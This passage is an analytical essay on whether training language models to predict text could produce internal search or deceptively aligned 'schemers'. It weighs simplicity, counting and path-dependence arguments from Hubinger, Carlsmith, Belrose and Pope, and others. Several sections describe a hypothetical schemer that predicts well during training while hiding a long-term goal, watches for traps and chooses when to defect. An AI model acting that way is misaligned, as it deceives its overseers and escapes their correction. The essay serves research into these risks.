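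One of the rules might also develop into general problem-solving. SGD can change the weights only between batches, but a network that reasons while processing a video can work out where a man who left by the back door is likely to reappear. It would then predict better from the same stored knowledge.

The commenter was unsure that training would produce internal search. The network has access only to its current input, while SGD uses the whole training set, so the network's own reasoning might not be much better than rules already learned in training. Reasoning also takes longer than applying a rule, and there may be a limit to how complex the rules become. The commenter concluded only that a search with some unintended objective is a plausible result of training for superhumanly detailed world models.

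The later comment, on Scherlis's post, concentrated on the procedure that extracts the forecast. For text, the ideal version of that procedure is a sum:

P(next token | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) · P(next token | s, text)

Here s runs over the situations that could have produced the text. Suppose that, judging from a doctor's letter so far, the patient has an 80% chance of a bacterial infection and a 20% chance of a viral one. If the doctor would write "antibiotics" next 60% of the time in the bacterial case and 10% of the time in the viral case, the correct probability for that word is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

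This averaging involves no search, but the number of situations makes it difficult. Thirty undecided yes-or-no details allow about 1.07 billion combinations, and for each one the network might need a long simulation to find out what the doctor would write. With limited computation, it has to skip nearly all of this work. It should work out the diagnosis and ignore the colour of the waiting room. It also has to choose how much detail to simulate, since predicting a newspaper report of a chess match may require only the result, while predicting the score sheet requires every move. Then it has to express what it has found in the doctor's vocabulary and abbreviations.

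Any practical predictor has to be selective in this way. Even some researchers who think predictors are comparatively safe accept that a competent one will have to manage its own computation, and that this makes it a mesa-optimiser of a sort. But selection doesn't always require search. A network that has learned to attend to the diagnosis in medical letters selects what to compute without comparing alternatives. It is searching only if it considers several possible computations, estimates how much each would improve the forecast, and runs the best. The commenter expected that complex simulations would need general-purpose search at this stage, but did not show that learned habits would be insufficient.

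A reader of the 2022 argument asked whether a program that queries a Bayes net would count as a mesa-optimiser. If the world model were a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, the program could query it by passing updated probabilities between neighbouring variables until the probabilities stopped changing. This is arguably an optimisation algorithm, but its only objective is to get the probabilities right, so calling it a mesa-optimiser would not make it any more alarming.

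### When search pays

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings, not by what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching and no search happens inside the cap.

Training can likewise do the searching in advance and leave the network with a set of finished rules, or it can produce a network that searches for itself each time. Hubinger and colleagues used a toy model to compare the two. Let P be the total amount of optimisation that training can supply, and N the number of situations the network will face, each of which needs its own separate policy. Let x be the amount of optimisation the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the cost, during training, of building a network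 that can do it. The total optimisation applied to each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and building a search that adds 10 units in each situation takes 4,000 units. With 100 situations, ready-made rules get 100 units each, while the searching network gets 60 + 10 = 70. With 1,000 situations, the rules get 10 units each and the searching network gets 6 + 10 = 16. The two are equal when the number of situations, N, is f(x)/x, which is 400 here, and the searching network does better above that.

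Text covers varied situations, but they overlap a great deal. Grammar and facts learned from one page help with thousands of others, so a language model doesn't need a separate policy for every passage. Hubinger and colleagues' model therefore probably overestimates how soon search becomes useful for a language model. They themselves described its assumptions as questionable.

Limited storage also favours search. No network has enough weights to store a reply to every chess position, and a general method for finding replies takes far less space. But a compact method need not involve search. A program can reconstruct a film of a falling apple from the first frame and the strength of gravity by applying a rule repeatedly. Limited storage therefore favours computing answers over memorising them, and whether the computation involves search depends on what produced the data. Some text comes from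 people who were searching for a good move or a proof, so predicting it may involve search too.

Predicting people who plan may also help to produce search directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system that can reason about other people's optimisation could probably reuse the same machinery to optimise for itself. In the discussion of their paper, a participant distinguished between a network that consults its model of human planning as a source of information and one whose own algorithm becomes a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that is a good way to approximate human-like output. The second possibility is much more worrying, though the person who explained it conceded that it was speculative. Suggested examples of tasks where it might apply were writing fiction and criminal court judgments, and language models train on plenty of both.

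However, search takes time. It has to run again for every input, whereas a learned rule gives its answer at once, so a limit on running time shifts the work into training. Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured networks of heuristics for many systems of 2019, whose developers spent far more computation on training than on use. They made an exception for games like chess, where they thought a simple network that played well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

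### Predicting a strong player's move

Suppose a base model is continuing the record of a chess game, and a strong player is about to move. If there are 30 legal moves at every turn, looking ahead two moves by each player means considering 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 lines. A predictor that copied this search in full would have to evaluate 810,000 final positions and then work backwards to find the best first move.

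A single forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one forecast, has a fixed number of layers. The grandmaster-level chess network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) has 15. It learned by playing against itself rather than by predicting people, but it gives an idea of scale. Between layers, the network passes along 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 65,536 numbers. To hold every line of play at once, about twelve lines would have to share each number. Depth is less of a problem, because four steps forward and four steps back could fit into 15 layers if each step took one layer.

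Alpha-beta pruning, the classic method in chess programs, reduces the number of lines by abandoning each one as soon as it can no longer affect the choice. If it always tries the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799 final positions and still returns the same move as a full search. But this ordering requires a good sense of which moves look promising. A player who relies on that sense alone might consider only three moves at each ply, which leaves 81 lines, but will occasionally miss a surprising sacrifice.

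Good enough heuristics might replace looking ahead altogether. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks of up to 270 million parameters that learned to predict how the chess engine Stockfish evaluates each legal move. Stockfish searches, and its 15 billion evaluations took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of unparallelised running time. The largest networks reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess, on the website Lichess, with no explicit search when they played. In effect, Stockfish had done the search for them in advance. The networks did not copy Stockfish perfectly, and *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) judged a perfect copy still out of reach.

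"No explicit search" means that nobody added a search program to the network. Its layers might still have learned to compare a few lines of play internally, as Hubinger and colleagues expected. Finding out requires experiments on the network's internals, because playing strength can't settle the question. Some of these experiments have found planning.

Predicting a person's chess move is also a different task from finding the best one. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether search improves these predictions by adding an external tree search to networks that imitate human players. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900. With some further processing, the search also lowered the predictive loss. But when Jacob and colleagues let the search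 override the imitation network more freely, accuracy on the weaker players fell to 47.4%, because a search that is too good at chess predicts moves these players would never find.

Other results vary with the players' strength. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that search barely improved accuracy across all human moves, from 55.7% to 55.9%. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports a much larger gain among elite players. Carlson took the sixteen moves that a human-move predictor considered likeliest, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. On blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% and the loss fell by 18.5%. Carlson attributed the gain to search, based on comparison runs that used the same data without engine evaluations. The original predictor was weak at this level, so a better one might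 have achieved some of the gain without the engine. Carlson also supplied engine evaluations mainly for players rated above 2800, so the tiny improvements at lower ratings don't test whether search helps there.

These experiments support a modest version of the claim that prediction needs search. Records of strong players contain some information that a good imitation network misses and a search recovers. Records of ordinary players contain little of it, so SGD would gain little from building a search until it had made the easier improvements. The search ran outside the network in all three cases, so the results don't show whether SGD would find one.

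Written reasoning relaxes the limit on layers. A model with 15 layers that writes 200 tokens of analysis before naming a move runs a forward pass for each token, or 3,000 layers in sequence. The text also stores intermediate results, and Hubinger and colleagues listed the ability to save and recall information among the conditions that favour learned search. During prediction training, however, the network writes no text of its own. Most game records give only the moves, so it has to predict each move without first writing any analysis. Written reasoning therefore extends what a base model can do in use, but prediction training doesn't reward the model for using it. Written reasoning also lets people read at least part of the search.

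### Whether transformers search at all

Several participants in the thread doubted that language models contain anything like a general search. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer reads a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. A final step converts the list into token scores. A technique called the logit lens applies this step to the list after an intermediate layer, and often produces a reasonable prediction. One participant took this as strong evidence against a search between world model and output, because the intermediate results are only one linear transformation away from a prediction.

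The commenter replied that the same problem then arises in each layer. If every layer refines a forecast, it has to advance the simulation and also compute what the new state implies for the next token. The commenter agreed that today's language models could not run a general-purpose search at each such step.

The logit lens shows the layer at which a forecast becomes readable, but not how the network reached it. If a knight move is the favourite after layer 10 of 15, the earlier layers may have compared several lines or recognised a familiar pattern. The technique provides evidence against a long translation step at the very end of the network, but much weaker evidence about whether the earlier layers plan.

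Another participant suggested that a language model might resemble a fuzzy lookup table with a vast number of mostly shallow patterns. When a pattern matches the text, it quickly adds its own prediction to the residual stream. In chess, one pattern might raise the probability of castling when the king is still in the centre, and another might favour recapturing a piece. An elaborate translation step would be wasteful in such a network because it would have to be present wherever a pattern produces a prediction. The participant called this a tentative guess, based partly on findings that deep networks behave like huge collections of fairly shallow paths.

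A third reader thought it a fallacy to infer that a model's parts simulate things because the model does. This is the same as the earlier objection that "simulator" describes only outward behaviour. The network rated 2895, for example, plays like someone who calculates, but we can't tell from its play alone whether it does. We also can't infer that a model never plans because it usually behaves as if it relied on shallow patterns, since it may still plan when the text requires it.

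The two sides largely agreed that transformers are badly suited to general-purpose search, but drew opposite conclusions. The participant who favoured shallow patterns noted that transformers had remained the leading architecture for over five years despite many attempts to improve on them, and concluded that search probably isn't important for powerful thinking. The commenter concluded that transformers are too weak. In the commenter's view, a network that can't search can't simulate researchers faithfully enough to speed up alignment research, and any architecture that could do so would support search and bring back the danger.

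This rejoinder is much weaker if the model can write out its reasoning, because many forward passes together may do what a single pass cannot. The commenter partly granted this, saying that shallow patterns might include planning heuristics general enough to produce new inferences over many steps, though probably very inefficiently. A useful model might therefore carry out a general search across its written reasoning without doing so inside any single pass.

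### Four places for a search

Suppose someone did find a search inside a base model that was predicting a chess game. This could mean any of four things.

| Where the search sits | What it compares | What counts as best |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one simulated character | The character's possible moves | Whatever this character wants, here to win |
| In a planning routine that all characters share | Possible actions of whoever the text describes | The goal the text implies for that person |
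| In the choice of what to compute | Possible computations, such as which lines to examine | The most accurate forecast for the effort |
| In an agent that controls every output | Possible forecasts | Their consequences for the agent's own goal |

A model runs a character's search only while it is predicting that character. For example, the search for checkmate stops when the game ends and the text turns to the weather. A shared planning routine stays in the weights, but its goal changes with the character being predicted. The search over computations always has the same standard, accuracy. A model with such a search is a mesa-optimiser by the usual definition, and it is also still a predictor.

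Only the controlling agent optimises against the simulated world, because only it chooses the model's outputs based on their consequences. The chess player also chooses moves based on their consequences, but on a simulated board, and the model outputs a forecast of his choice. If he is tired and about to blunder, predicting the blunder gives the lowest loss, even though a search for the best move would reject it. A controlling agent would also predict the blunder while that served its goals, but could stop once it didn't.

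This agent corresponds to Azazel in the last story of *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, who is present whatever the prompt, so better prompting can't get rid of him.

A proof that good prediction requires search would therefore not establish that such an agent exists, because the other three kinds of search could be enough. To become a controlling agent, a shared planning routine would need to keep the same goal across texts instead of taking its goal from each one. It would also have to choose among the network's own outputs instead of a character's actions, and select them for their consequences outside the scene. All of this would have to happen without making predictions on the training text worse.

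The suggestion that a network could reuse its planning machinery addresses only part of this. One reader of Hubinger and colleagues objected that a network which used the same machinery to predict people and to pursue its own objective would contain an optimiser rather than be one. In that case, what matters is whatever controls how the machinery is used. The reply was that the machinery is learned and entirely internal, so the network could use it for either purpose. That makes reuse possible, but it doesn't explain why SGD would produce it.

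The commenter on Scherlis's post suggested another route, through the step that puts a result into words. The objective "translate this for humans" might be close to "convince humans of this", and a capable search could end up with the second instead of the first. But on training text, a persuasive but less accurate forecast raises the loss. A search that aimed to persuade would still have to predict accurately throughout training, so this route also requires a reason why training would favour such a search over one that aims at accuracy.

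Developers can't rely on penalising every search they find inside a model. The commenter pointed out that this might remove the model's ability to predict people, because people search and a model of the world has to include them. A useful inspection would have to identify which options a search compares and the criterion it uses to rank them. The participants in the thread could only guess whether training tends to produce agents at all.

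## Whether simplicity favours a predictor or an agent

A schemer and an honest predictor can have the same predictive loss, so something other than loss must determine which one training produces. If path dependence is high, the order in which the model learns things may determine it. If path dependence is low, different training runs produce similar models, and the likely result is the simplest model, or the one produced by the largest share of possible weight settings.

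In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) analysed high and low path dependence separately because there was evidence for both. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic learns nothing very useful for a long time and then finds exactly the right algorithm.

### Weighing models by length

Imagine that the weights are a long row of on-off switches. A certain model needs K of the switches in particular positions and works the same wherever the others are. The chance that a random setting of the whole row produces this model is

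2^(−K)

If a rival model requires 20 more switches to be in particular positions, its chance is smaller by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Twenty extra bits therefore reduce a model's weight by the same factor.

In most versions of the argument, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that does the same computation as the network. Experiments can partly test whether shorter programs take up more of weight space. Hubinger cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD is about as likely to arrive at a particular function as random sampling of weights is, counting only the samples that fit the training data. Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), mentions a related experiment on a network with many binary inputs and one binary output. Simpler functions turned up more often among random weights, though such functions are tiny compared with a language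 model.

The Levin bound is a theorem that the probability of random weights giving a function of complexity K is at most 2^(−K + c), where the constant c doesn't depend on the function. Carlsmith suspected that it is not very informative. Any probability distribution allows short codes for whatever it makes likely, so likely functions may count as simple by construction.

Simplicity can decide between two models only if their losses are nearly identical. If training weighed models by Bayes' rule, a model with a description 20 bits longer than another's would still be favoured if its total loss were more than 13.9 nats lower. Over a trillion training tokens, that is about 0.000000000014 nats per token. SGD is far less exact, but the example helps explain why the argument is mainly about agents that predict as well as a predictor does.

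### What each candidate has to encode

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues made the comparison for language models good enough to do intellectual work at a human level or above. They listed nine things that might be going on inside such a model, then dropped four. They rejected a loose collection of heuristics because predicting people should take some optimisation, and an agent devoted to a proxy such as good grammar because pursuing the proxy would eventually make its predictions less accurate. They also dropped two narrower kinds of text generator because predicting what people write requires a model of the world they live in.

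Ruling out the heuristics is the most doubtful of these steps, because nobody has settled how well a model can predict using a large store of shallow patterns. Simplicity still favours a general method over them, because it takes up less space in the weights.

| Candidate | What the weights must specify | What the model works out as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Loose set of heuristics | A vast number of separate rules | Which rules match the text |
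| Predictor | A world model, and how events in the world become training text | The probabilities of the next token |
| Agent that wants low loss | A world model, and low loss as a goal | Which forecast would score best if this text were in training |
| Deceptively aligned agent | A world model, and a long-term goal | That predicting well now serves the goal, and when to stop |

The goal of low loss needs the proviso about training because nobody computes a loss once the model is in use. With the proviso, an agent with this goal behaves much like a predictor. An agent that wanted accurate predictions over the long run might not behave like one, for the reason janus gave, and Hubinger and colleagues counted most agents of this sort as deceptive.

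Apart from the heuristics, all of the candidates need a good world model, and all need some procedure for getting from the world model to an output. Hubinger's talk had simplified the comparison by treating a model's complexity as a sum:

K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(search) + K(goal)

If every candidate has the same world model and search, simplicity favours the model whose goal has the shortest description. He did not claim that real networks divide neatly into these parts.

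### Why prediction may be the easiest goal to instil

For many training objectives, this sum favours the schemer. A model whose actual goal is to satisfy human preferences has to specify those preferences in its weights, or at least specify where to find them in its world model. A schemer can have a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and work out what its overseers like when it needs to know. Its goal therefore stays equally short however complicated the training objective becomes.

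Training a model only to predict removes most of this advantage. Predicting the next token is complicated almost entirely because the world is complicated, and the world model already covers that. Hubinger and colleagues thought that, given a good world model, the instruction to minimise the loss would be almost trivial to encode, and about as short as the simplest long-term goals. This is the main reason they called prediction the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of among approaches that might be both safe and competitive, though they still expected it to be hard.

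Whether simplicity favours a predictor also depends on the "camera", the process that turns events into training text. A predictor has to specify what counts as its data in situations that training never covered, such as when two websites might be the source or when no humans are left to collect data. The shortest solution is probably to consider every computable process that could be generating the data and weight each one by how well it fits. But a model that does this will give serious weight to the possibility that its data come from a simulation, which causes problems that prompts cannot fix. To rule this out, the model has to store information about which physical sources count, which takes extra bits.

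A schemer doesn't need to store a rule for unfamiliar cases, because it can work out in each case which forecast would gain it the most power. Hubinger and colleagues worried that this might be the most compact way to represent a camera that looks right on the training data. But a schemer also needs a camera of its own. If it wants paperclips, for example, it needs a way to judge how many paperclips any possible future contains. They concluded that the outcome probably depends on which camera takes more bits to describe, and they suggested collecting training data in as straightforward a way as possible, so that the honest camera has a shorter description.

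They gave two further reasons for optimism. Deceptive alignment requires situational awareness, an understanding of how the model itself fits into the world, which helps much less with predicting web pages than with acting as an agent. It also requires caring about the future, which predictive loss does not directly reward. Neither reason is decisive when path dependence is low. A model that predicts people well may already have planning machinery to reuse, and if the deceptive solution is shorter overall, training may find it even if situational awareness is not useful by itself.

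A different risk is that a predictor that manages its own computation might search for a program to solve some subproblem, then run a misaligned one that it finds. An aligned agent would have a reason to avoid this, but a predictor, which only outputs predictions, would not.

### Whether a schemer is a predictor with extra parts

Someone who heard Hubinger's talk objected that a schemer that predicts well must surely be strictly more complex than a predictor. They argued that it has to be able to do everything a predictor does, and also has to have a goal of its own, model the training process, and reason from one to the other.

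Hubinger replied that the schemer needs more computation but not necessarily a longer description. Its reasoning about training takes place in the activations, the temporary numbers a network computes from each input, and does not have to be written into the weights. If an honest model's aim is complicated, its weights have to store that aim, whereas a schemer works it out each time.

Three quantities make the disagreement easier to follow. Let *a* be the bits needed to make the world model serve prediction, *g* the bits for the schemer's goal, and *r* any extra bits for the machinery that turns this goal into good predictions. The schemer has the shorter description only if

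g + r < a

The objection assumes that *a* is zero, since a predictor seems to have no goal to specify. The reply assumes that *r* is zero, since a general planner would already know how to reason about training. If *a* is 30, *g* is 15 and *r* is zero, the schemer gets 2^15, or about 33,000, times the predictor's weight. If *r* is 40 instead, the predictor gets 2^25, or about 34 million, times the schemer's weight. These values are invented, and nobody has better estimates.

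Each assumption is somewhat too convenient. The camera problem shows that a predictor has to specify something. But a predictor could use a planner only when predicting people who plan, while a schemer has to use one for every token. Carlsmith also thought that reasoning about when to defect might take extra parameters. For prediction, the objection seems to me stronger than Hubinger's reply, because his reply was strongest for complicated aims and he agreed that prediction is a simple one.

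Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that pre-training would not make future language models deceptive, although his best guess for machine learning in general was that training would make models deceptive.

### Fifty bits in a trillion parameters

No one can check these sums, because no one can compute K for any of the candidates. To prove that a program is the shortest one for some job, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will ever finish running. A known program gives only an upper limit on K, and two upper limits don't show which of the true values is smaller. In any case, nobody has written out the program for a language-model predictor or a schemer.

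K also depends on the programming language. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists usually ignore. It matters here because, if the translation takes 1,000 bits, an algorithm that is 20 bits shorter than another in one language may be longer in a different one. Carlsmith therefore preferred to ask how many of the network's parameters an algorithm uses. Parameters are at least a resource that SGD has to work with, although he left open how to measure an algorithm's use of them.

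He estimated the possible saving in two ways. The first assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a schemer that left one out would save at most about a millionth of the network. But a schemer has to understand what training rewards, so it can't leave the concept out. The second estimate therefore counts only the extra parameters the honest model needs to make an existing concept serve as its goal.

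To estimate how many extra parameters an honest goal would need, Carlsmith imagined a world model with 2^50 concepts, each with its own 50-bit address. At one parameter per bit, an honest goal would need at most about 50 more parameters than the schemer's goal that needs the fewest, or one twenty-billionth of the network. He didn't see why a complicated concept should have a longer address than a simple one, and was puzzled that Hubinger thought prediction error was a much simpler goal than reward.

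The effect of 50 parameters in a trillion depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because a compact goal leaves more parameters free to improve the predictions, 50 parameters will hardly affect the loss. If SGD instead picks among equally good models in proportion to 2^(−K), 50 extra bits would make the honest model about a quadrillion times less likely, so this small difference could determine which model training produces. Carlsmith did not assume that SGD works in this second way.

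If training strongly favoured short goals, and the shortest long-term goal happened to be maximising hydrogen, training should also produce a hydrogen maximiser even if hydrogen had never been important in the training data. Carlsmith was sceptical of this. He added that such a preference would undermine the schemer's motive, because if SGD will reduce any goal to the simplest one, predicting well won't preserve the schemer's current goal. Hubinger answered that a model might still predict well in case it turned out to be the one that training favours. Carlsmith replied that a model which could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest would have no reason to expect this.

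### A price on computation

A schemer also has to think about more than a predictor does. In Carlsmith's account, it has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to defect. He thought the first might be fairly easy, but the second could take much more work if people are watching closely and setting traps. He compared it to deciding whether to attempt a coup in a police state whose officers keep staging fake opportunities.

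Suppose that training charges each model λ bits for every step of computation, so that its weight becomes

2^(−(K + λT))

where T is the number of steps. If a schemer's description is 15 bits shorter than a predictor's, but it needs ten more steps on each input, the two are equal when λ is 1.5. At any higher price the predictor wins.

Carlsmith made a rough comparison between the extra computation that scheming requires and the parameters it could save. In a network that can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence, ten steps of scheming use 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer could save at most 0.0001% of the parameters by leaving out a concept like honesty. He found it strange to expect this smaller saving to outweigh the extra computation, though he called the calculation very preliminary. The two percentages measure different resources, and no known rate converts one into the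 other. The ten steps might also run in parallel with useful work, in which case they would cause no delay.

A schemer could save time by storing the conclusion "predict well" instead of deriving it on every forward pass. But the stored conclusion would take up space in the weights. SGD might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, leaving something close to a predictor.

Developers could deliberately penalise extra computation more heavily by using smaller or shallower networks, or by making models reason in text that people can read. Hubinger thought that a strong bias towards speed would make models uncompetitive. He pointed to an experiment on a translation task in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data perfectly did worst on new data, while larger ones did better. He explained the result by arguing that real data follow simple patterns, which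 need not be quick to compute. The experiment is indirect evidence at best, because a smaller network has less storage as well as less computation.

Carlsmith's best guess was that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal. He also thought that both effects might be too small to matter in a real training run, compared with a decision such as when to stop training.

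### Counting goals

Another argument for schemers counts the possible goals instead of looking for the shortest one. Few goals amount to accurate prediction, but a model might predict accurately for the sake of almost any long-term goal, including paperclips, gold coins or the spread of some style of painting. There are therefore many more possible schemers than predictors. Mark Xu (2020), in *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment?*, reasoned that a random model which optimises for the training objective is probably deceptive, and that anyone who expects training to produce something else has to show that SGD favours it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general principle that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

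Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. Take a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer all of the questions is

19,999^100,000,000

Even among those that get all 992 examples right, almost all give nonsense on other sums. By the logic of counting, a trained network should do the same, but networks trained on this task do get new sums right.

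Bad solutions are also within reach. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks lay close in weight space to the ones that ordinary training finds. They scored below 53% on new examples, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for the ordinary network.

Belrose and Pope concluded that a kind of model is not more likely just because there are more possible models of that kind. They also rejected the idea that a mind has a separate part that stores its goal, which could be making paperclips as easily as predicting. In their view, a network learns many habits, and people use the word "goal" to summarise the resulting behaviour. They put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

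The parody refutes a counting argument that gives every possible function equal weight. It is weaker evidence against schemers, because a network that has memorised its sums fails on new ones, while a schemer would predict new text as well as old text during training. Good results on unseen documents therefore show that SGD avoids overfitting, but they don't rule out a schemer.

Other readers defended counting networks rather than functions. Many more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting this way correctly predicts that networks generalise. Steven Byrnes, in a comment written after the release of GPT-5, argued that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same when networks are counted. A description that specifies only that there is a goal, and leaves its content to whatever happens to be in memory, is shorter than one that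 also names a particular goal.

In Carlsmith's example, each goal has a 50-bit address, so specifying prediction takes 50 bits. If half of all addresses lead to goals that would motivate scheming, specifying only that the goal is one of these takes one bit. Schemers as a group then outweigh the predictor by 2^49 to one, a lead of 49 bits, before counting their extra reasoning. The simplest schemer on its own also has a 50-bit goal, so it only ties with the predictor. Prediction may therefore have to be much shorter to specify than a typical long-term goal. Being as short as the simplest one, as Hubinger and colleagues claimed it is, is not enough. If prediction's address took only five bits, perhaps because every training example involves prediction, the schemers' lead would fall to four bits, and a few bits of extra machinery would cancel it.

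One commenter objected that counting goals adds nothing once they are weighted by simplicity, and gave an example in which training worked better than a count of goals would suggest. An agent in a video game had learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to make the agent pursue the coin instead. Byrnes replied that a capable schemer could pass such a test whatever its goals, since it would collect coins for as long as that served them. But he agreed that scheming was far beyond the game-playing agent, and he wasn't sure it was a good way to think about current language models. If scheming is ruled out for other reasons, he wrote, counting goals provides negligible evidence of danger.

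Carlsmith had already declined to treat every model as equally likely. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is a poor guide to where Bob had dinner, because he may prefer Mexican food. Even a ratio of 2^100 schemers to one honest model might not be much of an obstacle to finding the honest one. If each gradient step could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would be enough, and a very large training run might have more than a million. But gradient steps can rule out schemers this way only if the gradient distinguishes them from honest models. If both have equal losses on every training text, the gradient provides little basis for selecting between them, and selection would have to depend on some other difference, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

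Carlsmith was "somewhat" persuaded by a vaguer version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He described this as closer to agnosticism than to a belief that SGD favours schemers. In *New report*, a summary of the same work, he called scheming a worryingly plausible outcome, but he was discussing advanced, goal-directed systems that developers had trained further after teaching them to predict.

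Belrose and Pope gave some direct reasons to think that SGD disfavours schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. Networks also tend to behave like collections of shallow networks, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. Carlsmith responded that such evidence was worth arguing for directly, because it could count against scheming even for someone persuaded by the counting argument. Neither tendency rules out a schemer by itself, because a model that predicts text well already has to change its forecast sharply on small cues, such as a single "not" in a contract.

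## How the order of learning could produce a goal-directed model

Even if a schemer has a shorter description than a predictor, SGD may never reach it, because each step only adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the current batch of text. SGD may have to take very different paths from a random start to reach two models with the same loss and description length, and it may be unable to reach one of them at all.

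### High and low path dependence

Comparing description lengths makes most sense if path dependence is low, meaning that similar training runs end in essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes high path dependence, where runs of the same training can produce very different models depending on the path each run takes.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, described the two extremes in terms of circuits, groups of connected units that together do one job. At the extreme of high path dependence, the circuits that form early differ between runs and survive to the end, so inspecting a model halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model. At the extreme of low path dependence, late training often replaces early circuits with more general ones, and the order of learning does not affect the finished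 model. Real training could mix the two. Similarity between runs is separate from similarity between the middle and end of a single run, and Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether the two are correlated.

High path dependence would partly help with safety, because developers could look for a hidden goal while the model was still simple enough to inspect and have some confidence that their findings would still hold later. But a bad goal that formed early would also last.

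Hubinger judged a route by how many separate changes it needs and how much each one improves performance when it occurs. The feared route to a scheming language model has about eight stages, and prediction training clearly produces the early ones.

### From random weights to a world model

Suppose a network with random weights must predict the next word of a page about a port in Ecuador, which breaks off at "The crew loaded forty crates of". The network has no goal and no knowledge, but its units already differ slightly, and some happen to respond to something useful. SGD strengthens those, so chance partly determines what each unit ends up doing.

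The loss then favours learning frequent patterns. If "the" makes up one token in twenty, learning only that fact lowers the loss on each "the" from the random network's 10.8 nats to 3.0, a gain of 0.39 nats per token averaged over all text. Suppose that working out somebody's plan would raise the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%, but only on one token in a million. The average gain would be 0.0000045 nats per token, about 87,000 times smaller. This difference gives SGD a much stronger push to learn word frequencies early than to learn planning.

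Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this process through more than 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three architectures. In all of them, the predictions came to fit the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences as training went on. Three simple measures, namely how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close it is in meaning to the context, explained up to 98% of the variation in word-level behaviour. Planning that matters only once in a million tokens would hardly affect that figure, so the result doesn't rule out such planning.

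Next come heuristics that work on many kinds of page. An induction head, for example, is a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If the port page has already mentioned "crates of bananas", this circuit makes "bananas" more likely the next time "crates of" appears. It works equally well on surnames and computer code, so learning it reduces the loss a lot. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that various circuits of this sort appear in one family of models after 2 to 10 billion training tokens, regardless of model size. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post counted the regular appearance of induction heads as evidence against path dependence.

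A network with a world model can predict "bananas" even if the page has not mentioned them, because it has learned what Ecuador exports. The same knowledge helps it predict trade statistics and sailors' memoirs. The world model can also develop gradually, since learning that Ecuador exports fruit improves predictions a little even before the network learns which fruit. Prediction training produces this stage too, although how detailed the world model becomes is less certain.

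### From search to a goal

Training on prediction favours internal search only where shortcuts fail, as they sometimes do when the model predicts the moves of strong chess players. Even then, the search can serve prediction, by finding a character's best move or the most likely continuation. The danger arises if a search that controls the network's outputs ranks them by something other than how well they predict the data.

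Hubinger calls such a standard a proxy when it went along with success early in training. The video-game agent that learned to run to the right had a proxy. While the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, aiming for the coin itself doesn't help the agent, but learning more about the level does. Hubinger expected SGD to improve goals and knowledge together on most complex tasks, perhaps with knowledge ahead of goals. The model might then understand its training before its goal was right.

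Prediction training leaves much less room for a proxy, because the loss includes a separate correction for every token. If the model gives a token probability p, and the token follows with frequency q, the average gradient on that token's score is

p − q

Training therefore corrects a search that favours bananas over accuracy wherever that preference affects the forecast. Hubinger made an exception for prediction because it is such a simple goal, though he added that it can still be quite complex.

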